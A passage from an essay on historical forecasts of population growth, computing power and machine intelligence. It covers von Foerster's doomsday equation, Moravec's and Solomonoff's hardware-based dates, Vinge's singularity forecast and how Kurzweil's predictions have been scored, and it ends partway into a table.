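The forecast has effectively failed, even though its error range runs to the middle of 2032. Moving t₀ to the end of that range and leaving K unchanged would still give more than 30 billion people in November 2026.

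Alan MacEachern, a historian at Western University in Canada, told Gibbs that he doubts von Foerster and his co-authors believed humanity would end on that day. His essay *Dr. Doom and the Housewife* (2026) draws on von Foerster's papers at the University of Illinois. Von Foerster had trained as a magician, and he and his co-authors worked on how they presented the prediction. They first planned to have humanity "choke" to death, then changed the word to the funnier "squeezed".

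Readers were unsure how to take the paper. Before publishing a letter about it, *Science* sent the letter to von Foerster, who took it for a criticism and wrote a withering reply. He learned at the last minute that the letter was a joke and had to revise his answer. His laboratory issued his report *The Numbers of Man, Past and Future* in 1966, so MacEachern's further claim that he never wrote about human population again isn't quite right.

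The best contemporary account is probably Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D*, which reported in 1960 that von Foerster did not really expect an infinite population and was using the equation to draw attention to a warning. Luis Rocha, whose early career von Foerster supported, discussed the paper with him and gives a similar account in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation* (2026). He describes the paper as a tongue-in-cheek way of urging people to act on population growth before the planet's limits curbed it.

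Rocha goes further and suggests that von Foerster's larger point was that past data cannot predict a system that adapts and regulates itself. That would fit von Foerster's position as a leader in cybernetics, the study of how systems control themselves. But the point is hard to find in the paper, where von Foerster boasts of how well past data would have predicted doomsday from the time of Charlemagne onwards.

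The authors most likely meant both the curve, as a description of the past, and the warning seriously, and treated the exact date as a stunt. The line under the title makes the prediction conditional on growth continuing as it had for two thousand years, but the authors gave no probability that it would. Growth slowed, so strictly speaking the prediction was never tested.

They did make one unconditional forecast, that technology would feed the growing population for at least three more generations. They expressed "considerable confidence" in it, although others expected mass starvation. The forecast has mostly held up so far, and DeGeurin credits them for it.

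Cohen's other criticism is that von Foerster did not allow for people choosing to have fewer children. That is true of the equation, in which growth per person can never fall, but it is less fair to the paper. Von Foerster and colleagues wrote that the way to avoid doomsday was to halve the birth rate, so that the average family had slightly more than two children, and birth rates have since fallen by almost exactly half. They did not foresee how this would happen. They imagined a control mechanism for the whole population, a "peoplo-stat", mentioned proposals such as heavy taxes on families with more than two children, and thought it would be extraordinarily difficult.

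In November 1960, a housewife in Wolfville, Nova Scotia, wrote to von Foerster after reading about the paper in *Time*. She had two teenage daughters and was pregnant again in middle age. In the letter, which MacEachern found, she wrote that overpopulation would soon be under control if women could have only the children they wanted, but that doctors gave them birth control that was only half safe and the law allowed them no other choice. Von Foerster replied that he agreed wholeheartedly. Her explanation is much closer to what happened than the peoplo-stat was, though China and some other governments did use coercion.

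### More people, more ideas

In the equation, growth speeds up as population rises, but the 1960 paper explains this only in general terms, through communication and coalitions. Many later readers have attributed it to technology, with larger populations producing more technology, which in turn speeds population growth. The blogger Scott Alexander gave a popular version of this explanation in Slate Star Codex's *1960* (2019), which he based on a conversation with the AI researcher Paul Christiano and labelled very speculative.

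The population of an island with enough coconuts for 100 people cannot stay above 100 until somebody works out how to farm coconuts or catch fish. Population therefore depends on technology. The rate of discovery also depends on how many people there are to make discoveries, so population growth speeds up the discoveries that allow further growth.

A short calculation gives von Foerster's equation. Let A be the level of technology, and suppose the population always grows to the limit that technology allows, so N = cA. Suppose also that each person has the same small chance each year of making a discovery that raises A by a fixed percentage. Then the percentage growth rate of A is proportional to N. Population grows at the same percentage rate as A, so

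dN/dt = gN²

where g is a constant. This is the 1960 equation with k = 1, and the fitted value was 0.99.

The agreement is striking, but the argument depends on how much each discovery adds. If a discovery adds a fixed amount of food instead of a fixed percentage, A grows by an amount proportional to N, which gives an ordinary exponential with no singularity. Discoveries can also lose some of their proportional effect as the easy ones run out. The loop then still reaches infinity, but later, as long as each doubling of technology cuts the percentage gain from a discovery by less than half. A discovery that everyone can use, such as a better crop, does more good in a larger population, which is a reason to expect percentage gains. Alexander notes that discoveries get harder over time.

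According to Alexander, the loop broke around 1960. For most of history, more food had led to more people, but in the twentieth century couples began having fewer children than they could afford to feed. The loop would have failed eventually anyway, because a pregnancy takes nine months however rich the parents are. Machines replaced some of the missing labour, but, as Alexander puts it, "tractors can't invent things". He argues that this also explains why the world economy stopped accelerating. Its doubling time had been falling for thousands of years, on a trend that would have reached zero in the early twenty-first century, but it levelled off around 1960.

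His claim that population left the curve in 1961 is a few years too early, since growth was still faster than the formula's for most of that decade. The evidence on the economy is weaker. A reader on the forum LessWrong, where *1960* was also posted, objected that Alexander had plotted doubling times against the number of years before 2020 on a logarithmic scale, which stretches out the most recent decades. When the reader counted back from 2050 or 2100 instead, a straight line ran close to the recent points too, and the break nearly vanished. Alexander replied with a graph by Christiano that shows the same levelling off but plots doubling time against the size of the economy, which doesn't require choosing a date. This answers the objection about the date, but not the same reader's complaint that the graph left out some data, including periods when the economy shrank.

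Alexander then suggested that AI could restore the loop. Money used to buy food, which supported more people, who made more discoveries. If machines can do research, money can buy more machines, whose discoveries bring in more money, without the twenty-year wait for a new researcher to grow up. He thought this would work even if the machines were not much cleverer than people.

However, it has to be possible to increase research simply by buying more machines. One commenter on Slate Star Codex pointed out that AI would make human researchers more productive well before it replaced them. Alexander agreed but doubted that this would be enough. He replied that if one AI system doubles a scientist's output, a second will not triple it, so the number of scientists still limits growth.

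Even if AI does close the feedback loop, the date of the singularity depends on k, and we can't infer k for machines from the history of human population. The time left is k divided by the growth rate. For a world economy growing 3% a year, the singularity is 33 years away if k = 1. If discoveries get harder so quickly that doubling the economy raises its growth rate by only 7%, k is about 10 and the singularity is more than 300 years away.

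## 1985 to 1998: dates worked out from computer speed

From the mid-1980s, a few forecasters predicted when machine intelligence would arrive by comparing computers with brains. They estimated how many operations a second a human brain performs, extended the trend in how much computing a dollar buys, and looked for the year when computers would reach the brain's level. The roboticist Hans Moravec made most of these calculations. Ray Solomonoff added a feedback loop like von Foerster's, and Vernor Vinge based his dates for the singularity largely on the hardware trend. Ray Kurzweil later relied on the same trends.

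This method gives a date only for the hardware. To get a date for intelligence, you also have to assume that somebody will write the software soon after the hardware exists.

### From a retina to a brain

Nobody knows how to count a brain's operations directly, so Moravec started with a part of it that he thought he could imitate. The retina, a patch of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, detects edges and movement and sends the results down the optic nerve, which has about a million fibres. Moravec had spent years on programs that did the same job for robots. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, reckoned that a program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, that the retina handles about ten images a second, and that the brain has about 100,000 times its volume:

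1,000,000 fibres × 100 instructions × 10 images a second × 100,000 = 10¹⁴ instructions a second

Engineers at the time measured speed in MIPS, or millions of instructions per second, so the brain came out at 100 million MIPS.

The last multiplication is the least certain. The same paper gives the retina 100 million neurons and the brain 100 billion, so scaling by neuron count would multiply by only 1,000 and give 10¹². In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) explained that he preferred to scale by volume because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina. He also had to assume that the rest of the brain is about as easy to imitate as the retina. His figure allows each neuron about 1,000 instructions a second, which he admitted was probably too few to simulate a neuron. He was counting on efficient programs to reproduce what thousands of neurons do together.

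Moravec used chess to check his estimate of the brain's computing power. Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second, and an ordinary computer needs about 16,000 instructions to examine each one. On chess, Deep Blue was therefore equivalent to a computer running at about 3 million MIPS, one-thirtieth of his figure for the brain. He thought it plausible that Garry Kasparov could apply about one-thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. This is weak support for the estimate, because Moravec had no separate measurement of that fraction, and a thousandth might have sounded plausible too if Deep Blue had won with a thousandth of the brain figure.

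His estimates also rose over time. More recently, Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and compared four estimation methods for *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain* (2020).

| Estimate | Operations a second | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1970s | 10¹² | Switching in the brain compared with switching in circuits |
| Moravec, 1988 | 10¹³ | Retina, scaled up by neuron count |
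| Moravec, 1998 | 10¹⁴ | Retina, scaled up by volume |
| Carlsmith, 2020 | 10¹⁵ | More likely than not enough, given the right software |

One of Carlsmith's methods, which models how neurons signal to one another, gave anything from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷.

### From a brain to a date

Moravec based his forecast on when computing power equal to a brain's would cost about $1,000. In 1998 the largest supercomputers could do a few million MIPS but cost tens of millions of dollars, and he didn't expect anyone to use one to imitate a single person when people were so much cheaper.

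A good desktop computer managed about 500 MIPS in 1998. The estimate for the brain, 100 million MIPS, is 200,000 times that, so computers would have to double in speed between 17 and 18 times to reach it. According to Moravec, computers had doubled in capacity every two years after the war, every 18 months in the 1980s and every 12 months by the late 1990s. At one doubling every 18 months, they would match the brain estimate in 2024. Moravec wrote that hardware this fast would appear in the 2020s and that home computers would have it before 2030.

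The table shows how the date changes if the brain estimate is wrong by a factor of 1,000 in either direction.

| Brain estimate | Doubling every 12 months | Every 18 months | Every 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹¹ | 2006 | 2009 | 2013 |
| 10¹⁴ | 2016 | 2024 | 2033 |
| 10¹⁷ | 2026 | 2039 | 2053 |

If an estimate of the brain's computing power is wrong by a factor of 1,000, the forecast date for matching hardware moves by only 15 years, because a factor of 1,000 is about ten doublings of computer speed at 18 months each. This tolerance for error makes the method attractive. The philosopher Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, compared several brain estimates in this way and made a case for superhuman AI by about 2033.

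The doubling time is much less forgiving. If computing power doubles every four years, the same factor of 1,000 is worth 40 years.

A forecast also depends on whether anyone will pay for the machine. In a 1970s essay, *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, Moravec wrote that computers fell short of the brain by a factor of about a million, that electronics could close the gap in ten years, and that human equivalence might come in the following decade. He imagined a project on the scale of the Apollo moon landings, with a million processor chips wired together for a few billion dollars. No government offered the money, and by the end of the decade he had moved his estimate to about 20 years, if people put in as much effort as the weapons laboratories did.

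### Solomonoff's infinity point

Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, combined a hardware trend with a list of research milestones. Milestone A was the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, and researchers had yet to reach the others.

| Milestone | When Solomonoff expected it |
|---|---|
| B: a general theory of problem solving | 1 to 50 years after 1985, more likely 2 to 25 |
| C: a machine that can usefully work on improving itself | 5 to 10 years after B |
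| D: a machine that can read almost any English text and use what it reads | 5 to 10 years after B |
| E: problem solving near the human level in fields such as mathematics and science | A few years after C and D |
| F: the capacity of the whole computer science community | About 10 years after E |
| G: many times that capacity | About 11 years after F |

His more likely figures put Milestone E between about 1995 and the mid-2020s. Language models could read almost any English text by the early 2020s, and by 2026 AI systems were solving research problems in mathematics, so he did well on D and arguably on E. But a forecast with such a wide range is easier to get right, and his reasoning was less successful. He called the general theory the critical bottleneck, but machines reached D without one. He was right, though, that programming every shade of meaning by hand would be too much work,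 and that the machine would have to learn language from examples.

For the last step, Solomonoff wrote two equations. Let c be the size of the computer science community, counting people and machines together, with the human community as 1. Let x be the computing power that a dollar buys, and R the rate of spending on machine researchers. Then

dc/dt = Rx

d(ln x)/dt = Ac

Money buys researchers, and researchers make computing cheaper. He set A at 0.173, so that human researchers alone would double x every four years. Combining the equations gives

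dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R

When c is large, the c² term dominates, and the equation becomes von Foerster's with researchers in place of people. For any positive R, c reaches infinity at a finite date.

Solomonoff guessed that the hardware to match one brain cost $10 million in 1985. He thought ten thousand such machines would match the computer science community, and at that price they would cost $100 billion. If the price halved every four years, they would cost about $100 million in 2025. If somebody then spent $10 million a year on them, the "infinity point" would come about 11 years later, in 2036.

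He did not expect a literal infinity. Infinities in science usually mean that the equations have stopped being valid, he wrote, and he claimed only that the community would grow at least a hundredfold. But almost all the growth in his model comes at the end. The community reaches 10 times its human size about 14 months before infinity and 100 times only six weeks before, so even the hundredfold claim relies on the equations almost until they break down.

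Solomonoff's inputs were also far off. Computing became cheaper much faster than he assumed, and with a halving time of 18 months his equations reach infinity in about 2006. But he priced the brain far too low by Moravec's standards. Ten million dollars would not quite have bought a Cray 2, the leading supercomputer of 1985. In *The Universal Robot*, Moravec estimated that one Cray 2 could match a single retina and that a whole brain would take ten thousand of them. Solomonoff hoped to save money with large parallel machines, but not that much. If his brain price is also raised ten-thousandfold, the equations reach infinity in about 2026.

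So two large errors nearly cancel. The 2036 date has not yet passed, but a dramatic event that year would be poor evidence that his calculation was sound. In an afterthought to the paper, he conceded that his brain price might be too low by a factor of 3 to 10. He thought this might not matter much, because a single large machine would be more productive than the same computing power divided among separate researchers.

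### Vinge's two deadlines

Vinge opened the abstract of his 1993 essay with the forecast "Within thirty years, we will have the technological means to create superhuman intelligence." He repeated the thirty-year forecast in the main text and mentioned the writer Charles Platt's complaint that AI enthusiasts had been making claims like this for the last thirty years. He then gave a more specific forecast: "I'll be surprised if this event occurs before 2005 or after 2030."

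He presented the essay at a NASA symposium at the end of March 1993, so the thirty years ended in March 2023. OpenAI had released GPT-4 two weeks earlier. It knew far more facts than any person but still made elementary mistakes in reasoning, so it was not superhuman across the board. The forecast failed, because he predicts in the main text that superhuman intelligence will be created, not just that the means will exist. A defender could say that the "technological means" existed by then, if the computers of 2023 needed only better software.

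The other forecast, Vinge's, runs to the end of 2030. Its early limit has proved right, while Herbert Simon, I. J. Good and Marvin Minsky did not get even that much right. If we take "surprised" to mean a 10% chance that the event falls outside his range, Vinge will have a Brier score of 0.01 if superhuman intelligence arrives by the end of 2030 and 0.81 if it does not.

Vinge said he based his forecast largely on hardware. He described a 1992 workshop at Thinking Machines Corporation, a maker of parallel computers, where most participants accepted Moravec's estimate that computers would match the brain in ten to forty years. That means 2002 to 2032, almost the same as Vinge's own range. But Vinge also thought that developing the software would involve many false starts and that self-aware machines would probably need hardware substantially more powerful than a brain, which makes his range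 look a little early.

A minority at the workshop thought that single neurons might do far more computing than most people believed, which could leave the machines of 1992 short of the brain's power by a factor of ten billion. Closing that gap would take 33 doublings, or 50 years at 18 months each. Vinge thought that in this case hardware would stop improving before it closed the gap, because engineers could not automate the design of such complicated chips, so he didn't just add 50 years to his date.

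He listed four routes to superhuman intelligence (AI, computer networks, close links between people and computers, and biology) and was more confident because there were several. But by his own account three of them depended on better hardware, so they could have failed together, which weakens his argument. He also thought that amplifying human intelligence would very likely be easier than building AI from scratch, because evolution had already solved the hardest problems. By 2026 AI had advanced much further than the other routes.

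Vinge kept to his range for the next two decades. In notes from 2003, included in the reprint *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 2013), he called it still reasonable. In the mid-2000s he told Reason magazine that he thought the world was on track, though the singularity might not happen at all. In notes for a conference talk, Vinge (2010) pointed out that the fastest computers had reached petaflops, or 10¹⁵ operations a second, so the hardware was on Moravec's schedule. He also listed another route, "Digital Gaia", in which sensors and processors embedded in everything become intelligent together.

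In an interview with Ottinger (2011), *A Chat with Vernor Vinge*, Vinge said he would be surprised if the singularity had not happened by 2030, barring a catastrophe such as nuclear war. *The Singularity and Schools* (Danaylov, 2012) also reports that he held to 2030. Vinge died in March 2024.

### Whether speed is enough

In his 2003 notes, Vinge said that the 1993 essay had left out the best argument against him, which was that even with fast enough machines, people might never work out how to organize the parts into a mind. He half-seriously proposed a law that software effectiveness grows only with the logarithm of hardware effectiveness, so each doubling of computer speed would add only a fixed amount to the software's effectiveness. In a 2007 talk, *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, he called failure to "do the software" a plausible reason the singularity might never come.

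John McCarthy had held a stronger version of this view since the 1970s. Moravec, his student at Stanford, recalls him arguing that computers were already fast enough for human-level AI and that the field needed theoretical breakthroughs, which McCarthy jokingly put at two Newtons and three Einsteins. If McCarthy was right, the date can't be predicted from computer speeds.

Moravec answered that the computers AI researchers used had not become much faster between 1960 and 1990. General computing power grew a hundred thousandfold in that time, but AI's share of the money shrank and more groups competed for it. They bought cheaper machines instead of faster ones, so a typical AI program still ran at about 1 MIPS, which on his scale is barely enough to match an insect. From 1990 the power available to each program doubled every year, reaching 500 MIPS by 1998, and long-stalled projects began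 to work. Programs could read print, take dictation and steer a van across the country. On this account, Simon and the other early optimists failed because their computers were too slow.

That fits the facts, but so does a slow build-up of better ideas over the same decades. In an exchange published with the 1998 paper, the economist Robin Hanson raised the question of whose computer is supposed to matter (Hanson and Moravec, 1998). If progress depends on the speed of the median researcher's machine, he asked, why not give supercomputers to a few researchers and fire the rest? This was an awkward question for Moravec, and AI companies have since done something similar, with rather good results, by concentrating enormous computers on a few training runs.

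### When the hardware arrived

Moravec's dates have been very good as hardware forecasts. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, he expected a $10 million supercomputer to reach 10 trillion operations a second by the end of 2009, and a $1,000 personal computer to match it by 2030. Virginia Tech reached the first target by 2004, with 1,100 Macintosh computers that cost about $6 million.

The table gives the years when machines first passed each estimate of the brain's computing speed. The home computer column uses the peak speed of a graphics card at ordinary numerical precision.

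| Operations a second | First supercomputer | Home computer | Moravec's date for home computers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 2002 | 2017 | By 2030 |
| 10¹⁴ | 2005 | 2025 | Before 2030 |
| 10¹⁵ | 2008 | Not by December 2026 | None |

The 2017 card cost about $700 and the 2025 card about $2,000, so the second was over his budget. AI programs can use much lower precision, though, and at that precision home computers passed 10¹⁴ several years earlier. Going from 500 MIPS in 1998 to 10¹⁴ in 2025 is one doubling every 18 months. The clock speeds of individual processors stalled in the mid-2000s, which might have looked like the levelling-off that Vinge had described as a sign of failure, but manufacturers kept raising total speed by putting more processors on each chip.

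AI lagged behind the hardware. In March 2004, two years after a supercomputer passed Moravec's 1988 brain estimate, the US defence research agency DARPA held a race for driverless vehicles across the Mojave Desert. The best vehicle covered about seven miles of the roughly 140-mile course. When Vinge reported in 2010 that the hardware was on schedule, no program could hold a sensible conversation on a wide range of subjects. In 2017, when home computers reached 10¹³, AI could beat the best Go players and transcribe speech, but it still couldn't converse. Language models could pass for people in five-minute tests only by 2025, the 10¹⁴ date for home computers.

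That last match is partly a coincidence, because the leading models did not run on home computers. Moravec had assumed that nobody would use an expensive machine to imitate one cheap human. But he also noticed that a robot's training, unlike a person's, can be copied. He predicted that factory computers, perhaps a thousand times as powerful as those in the robots, would process large training sets and pass the results to huge numbers of smaller machines. This is close to how AI companies work today, and it undermines his $1,000 rule, because a company can afford to spend billions on a trained system that millions of customers share.

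### Learning systems as a test

The best evidence for Moravec's view of computer speed came after 2010. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin. The main ideas in its design dated from the 1980s, but its makers trained it on two graphics cards made for video games, which together did about 3 trillion operations a second. Moravec had credited Deep Blue with the same speed at chess. AI systems then improved steadily as companies trained them on more data with more powerful computers.

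In 2020 the researcher Ajeya Cotra updated the old method in a report on "biological anchors". Her main change was to estimate the computing needed to train a human-level system, whereas Moravec had estimated the computing needed to run one. Training takes far more. GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, took about 10²³ operations to train, which would take 32 years on a machine with Moravec's 10¹⁴ operations a second. A person can finish a doctorate by about that age, but GPT-3 was nowhere near human level.

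Cotra's central estimate for human-level AI was in the 2050s. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, February 2026), Scott Alexander compared her inputs with what had happened since. She was close on hardware prices and on how much companies would spend. But she expected better algorithms to make training only about 30% more efficient each year, and the actual gain was about 200%. Over ten years, 30% a year compounds to a 14-fold gain, and 200% to a 59,000-fold gain. Correcting the inputs moves the date in a later version of her model from 2043 to 2030.

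These figures help settle the argument between Moravec and McCarthy. Each year, developers typically had 3.6 times as much computing power as the year before and used it 3.0 times as efficiently. Measured in doublings, better algorithms therefore supplied nearly half of the progress, which a forecaster who watched only the hardware would have missed. McCarthy was still wrong that the computers of the 1970s were fast enough. The two sources of progress aren't fully separate, since researchers also need fast computers to test new algorithms.

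There is much less support for treating the brain's computing power as the threshold for human-level AI. Nothing special happened when machines passed 10¹³, 10¹⁴ or 10¹⁵ operations a second. Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, called the approach a trick that never works. Alexander replied that Cotra's highest and lowest anchors cancel out, so dropping all but the most plausible one barely changes her date. *Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors* (2026) answers that estimating the computing power needed is the hard part, and that at least one forecaster who praised Cotra's model had replaced that part with his own figures. This objection has merit, because steady improvement with more computing power is a good reason to extend the trend but doesn't show where on it human-level AI lies.

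Yudkowsky also made his case too easy by having an imaginary Moravec of 1988 predict "strong AI" in about 2010. In the actual book, Moravec predicted a supercomputer as fast as the brain by about that date. Readers disagree about whether the book's heading about human equivalence in 40 years, or 2028, refers only to hardware. Moravec expected machines to surpass people in every important way in about 50 years, or around 2038. In 1998 he again predicted that this would take half a century, so his date for full human equivalence slipped by ten years while hardware progress stayed on schedule.

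Moravec's nearer-term forecast for robots was too optimistic. In a 1999 magazine article, *Rise of the Robots*, he expected that by 2010 mobile robots as big as people, with minds in many ways like a lizard's, would do simple chores. Some warehouses and hospitals had self-steering carts by then, but the chore robot in homes was a small disc that vacuumed the floor. The article's introductory summary gives 2050 as the date when robot brains will start to rival human intelligence, at least twenty years after he expected home computers to have the necessary hardware.

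He compared human abilities to a landscape that computers were slowly flooding. Arithmetic was in the lowlands, which were already flooded, and chess was in the foothills. The peaks were social interaction, locomotion and hand-eye coordination, which he expected the water to cover by about 2048. By December 2026 computers could handle much of conversation, but no robot could match the range of manual work that people do.

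## 1999 to 2026: Ray Kurzweil's dates and the scores of his earlier predictions

Ray Kurzweil compared computers with brains much as Moravec did, but he applied the trend to far more than robots. Since the 1990s he has published hundreds of dated predictions about phones, clothes, schools, medicine and war, along with two much bigger ones, human-level AI in 2029 and the singularity in 2045. The dates for many of the smaller predictions have passed, so people have been able to score them.

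### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil calls his theory the law of accelerating returns. In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil (2010) wrote that the capacity of an information technology, and the amount of it that a dollar buys, grow exponentially and predictably, even through wars and recessions. He attributes this to engineers always using the latest technology to build the next. Any one kind of hardware runs into limits, which push engineers to find a replacement. When they could no longer shrink vacuum tubes in the 1950s, they moved to transistors, and later to integrated circuits. He considers Moore's law, the doubling of the number of components on a chip every two years, the fifth stage of a trend that began with the machines that processed the 1890 US census.

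Kurzweil applies the law only to information technologies. When critics asked why razors, which had gone from one blade to two to four, didn't yet have eight, he replied that shavers are not an information technology. He includes medicine because researchers can now read the genome and design treatments on computers. He also traces the acceleration back through biological evolution in a chart of milestones, to which Andrey Korotayev later fitted a hyperbola.

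Kurzweil has described the growth in computing per dollar in two incompatible ways. In 2010 he called it "doubly exponential", which means that the doubling time keeps shrinking. In a 2024 interview with Science Friday he called it an "absolutely straight line on a logarithmic graph", which means that the doubling time is constant. By his own figures, which the website LifeArchitect quotes in *Ray Kurzweil*, a dollar now buys 75 quadrillion times as much computation as in 1939. That is about 56 doublings in roughly 85 years, or one every 18 months. Home computers have kept to that pace since 1998, so the straight line fits better, which makes the 2045 date less likely.

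### What 2029 and 2045 require

In his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, Kurzweil estimated that the brain performs 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second, 200 times Moravec's figure, and predicted that a $4,000 computer would match it in 2019. He allowed another ten years for the software, and thought researchers would get much of it by scanning the brain and copying its methods.

Kurzweil recalls that Stanford organized a conference about this forecast in 2000, where about 80% of the several hundred experts expected human-level AI but thought it would take a hundred years. This is his recollection, not a survey, but if it is roughly right, his date already looks much better than theirs.

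The 1999 book gave no date for a singularity. Its last scenario, set in 2099, described a world with no clear distinction between people and computers. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil brought the merger forward to 2045 on the basis of this calculation:

- One brain does 10¹⁶ calculations a second, so ten billion brains do 10²⁶.
- By the mid-2040s, $1,000 of hardware will also do 10²⁶.
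- The world will spend about $1 trillion a year on such hardware, which is a billion times $1,000.
- Each year's new machines will therefore do 10³⁵, a billion times as much as all human brains.

AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* points out that this does not explain why a billion is the right multiple. Kurzweil also expected dramatic events in the early 2030s, and it is unclear why those would not already transform the world. He also compares one year's production of machines with the whole stock of brains, although machines from earlier years would still be running.

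The price assumption is a bigger problem. The 2025 graphics card performs 10¹⁴ operations a second and costs $2,000. For $1,000 to buy 10²⁶ operations a second by 2045, computing per dollar would have to double about 41 times in 20 years, or about once every six months. At one doubling every 18 months, it would reach that level in about 2086.

Kurzweil answers that software improves too, and he now says the overall gain is the hardware gain multiplied by the software gain. If training algorithms kept tripling in efficiency every year, as they have recently, the two together would supply the missing factor by about 2043, in time for his date. But he did not use the software trend in his 2005 calculation, and the trend would have to last another 18 years.

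He repeated both dates in his 2024 book, *The Singularity Is Nearer*, and has kept to them since, but he has changed what he expects by 2029. He originally said that a computer would pass the Turing test by then. According to Lifeboat Foundation's *The Singularity Countdown*, a summary of his appearance on the Moonshots podcast, he now says that passing the test only shows that a computer matches an ordinary person, and that human-level AI needs expertise in thousands of fields and the ability to combine them, which is a harder standard to meet. TeamDay's *Ray Kurzweil 2029 AGI Prediction* quotes him as saying that people "really won't be convinced in 2026" but might be in 2027 or 2028, and that he still predicts 2029.

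His description of 2045 has become less definite. MIT News' *Ray Kurzweil ’70 reinforces his optimism in tech progress* (2025) reports him as saying that people will have fully merged with AI by then and that their intelligence will expand "a millionfold". The podcast summary gives a thousandfold, and both figures are supposed to describe the merged human mind. The 2005 book's factor of a billion is not comparable, because it was for all the world's new machines.

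A merger also requires a fast connection between brains and computers. Kurzweil expects microscopic robots in the brain's blood vessels to provide one in the 2030s. *Inside the race to put computers in the human brain* (Forlini, 2026) describes the companies now working on brain implants, including Neuralink and Synchron. The brain has about 86 billion neurons, and Neuralink's first implant had 1,024 electrodes, which let paralysed people move a cursor by thinking. In September 2026 Kurzweil became an adviser to Subsense, a start-up that wants to get nanoparticles into the brain through the nose, without surgery (Oreskovic, 2026, *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup*). He therefore has a professional interest in this forecast. In his latest public comment on the merger, in Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026), he gives no date and describes the merger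 ("We expand how we think") as a continuation of what people have always done.

*Welcome to the singularity* (Kahn, 2026) lists Sam Altman, Elon Musk and the founders of the payments company Stripe as technology leaders who said in 2026 that the singularity had begun. None of them claimed that people had merged with computers, so their statements don't show that Kurzweil's date of 2045 was 19 years too late.

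### Five scores for one forecaster

In January 2010 the blogger Michael Anissimov listed seven of Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 that seemed to be wrong. Kurzweil replied that the 1999 book contained 108 predictions and that 102 of them were correct or would be within a few years. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* (2010), a critique by the science journalist John Rennie, gives Kurzweil's breakdown. By October, Kurzweil counted 147 predictions for 2009 in the same book.

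Stuart Armstrong organized an outside check of Kurzweil's predictions. For *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013), he divided the text into 172 statements and asked nine volunteers to grade them on a five-point scale from true to false. A second group of volunteers graded them separately. In 2020 he recruited 34 people to grade 105 of the book's statements about 2019.

| Judges | Predictions | Right or mostly right | Partly right or undecided | Wrong or mostly wrong |
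|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, January 2010 | 108 about 2009 | 94% | 3% | 3% |
| Kurzweil, October 2010 | 147 about 2009 | 86% | 12% | 2% |
| Nine volunteers, 2013 | 172 about 2009 | 42% | 12% | 46% |
| Second volunteer group, 2013 | 172 about 2009 | 30% | 13% | 57% |
| 34 volunteers, 2020 | 105 about 2019 | 24% | 10% | 67% |

In the 2020 review, 12% of the grades were "true", 12% "weakly true", 10% "cannot decide", 15% "weakly false" and 52% "false" (the total is 101% because of rounding). The twenty-year predictions did much worse than the ten-year ones.

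The difference between 86% and 42% has several causes, and we can roughly estimate the size of two of them.

Kurzweil gave himself full credit for 12 predictions that he called "essentially correct" because he expected them to come true within a couple of years. Without that credit, his score falls from 86% to 78%. He defends the practice by citing a film he made, in which a computer fails the Turing test in 2029 and passes in 2033. He would then lose his bet on 2029, but he thinks his vision would still be essentially correct, because his critics were saying that it would take centuries or never happen. His argument has merit, since one critic called his forecast of a 20-petaflop supercomputer by 2009 "laughably wrong", but IBM had one running in 2012, only three years late.

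Kurzweil argued in 2010 that his predictions were for decades, not particular years, but in 2017 he told Fortune that 78% of them had been right "exactly to the year".

Splitting predictions into separate statements can explain only part of the gap between Kurzweil's score and the volunteers'. Kurzweil wrote that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, but that local roads would still be mostly conventional. One volunteer marked the first part false and the second true. Someone who counts this as two predictions would score it 50%, while someone who counts it as one might score it zero. Armstrong had 25 more statements than Kurzweil. If all 25 were wrong and nothing else changed, Kurzweil's 86% would fall to 74%, and counting the near misses as wrong too would lower it to 67%. The nine volunteers marked 48% of the statements right, excluding grades of "cannot decide".

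Most of the remaining gap seems to come from how generously the judges read vague wording. Kurzweil predicted that most portable computers would have no keyboards, and marked this correct by counting cameras and music players as computers. He predicted that people would typically have at least a dozen computers on and around their bodies, and got close to that number by counting the printer on the desk. He added that multi-core processors would soon take the total past a dozen. His evidence that computers were commonly embedded in clothing included a jacket with 18 pockets for gadgets. He insisted that three-dimensional chips were "commonly used", although he quoted a forecast that one leading type would have 6% of the semiconductor market by 2015.

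The volunteers may have graded Kurzweil too harshly. A reader of Armstrong's review suggested that they might not know how far the newest products had spread, and that strangers would be less charitable to Kurzweil than he is to himself. The two groups of volunteers also differed by 12 percentage points, so the 42% is imprecise. Still, both groups' scores were far below 86%.

None of these percentages accounts for how hard the predictions were. The prediction for 2019 that the volunteers rated most accurate was that the human underclass would still be an issue. Rennie argues that even Kurzweil's celebrated 1990 forecast of an online society was not very original, since in 1987 the French were already using almost three million terminals to look up phone numbers and chat with strangers. Many of the predictions also depend on the same trend in computing, so they tend to succeed or fail together.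 Armstrong thought that even 30% was much better than chance, but when readers asked how he had calculated chance, he conceded that there was no decent way to do it. He concluded that Kurzweil is an acceptable forecaster but very poor at assessing himself, which seems fair.

The 86% figure is still cited despite the criticism. Peter Diamandis, who founded Singularity University with Kurzweil, put it in the headline of *Ray Kurzweil, The Man Who Predicted the Future*, which advertised an event in May 2026. The programmer Dan Luu disputes the figure in a comparison of futurists that quotes an earlier example of Diamandis using it.

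### Right, but ten years early?

Kurzweil's defenders often say that he gets the technology right but the date about ten years too early. If they are right, his predictions for 2019 should come true by about 2029, and most should have been true or visibly close in December 2026.

| Prediction for 2019 | Position in December 2026 | Does a ten-year delay fit? |
|---|---|---|
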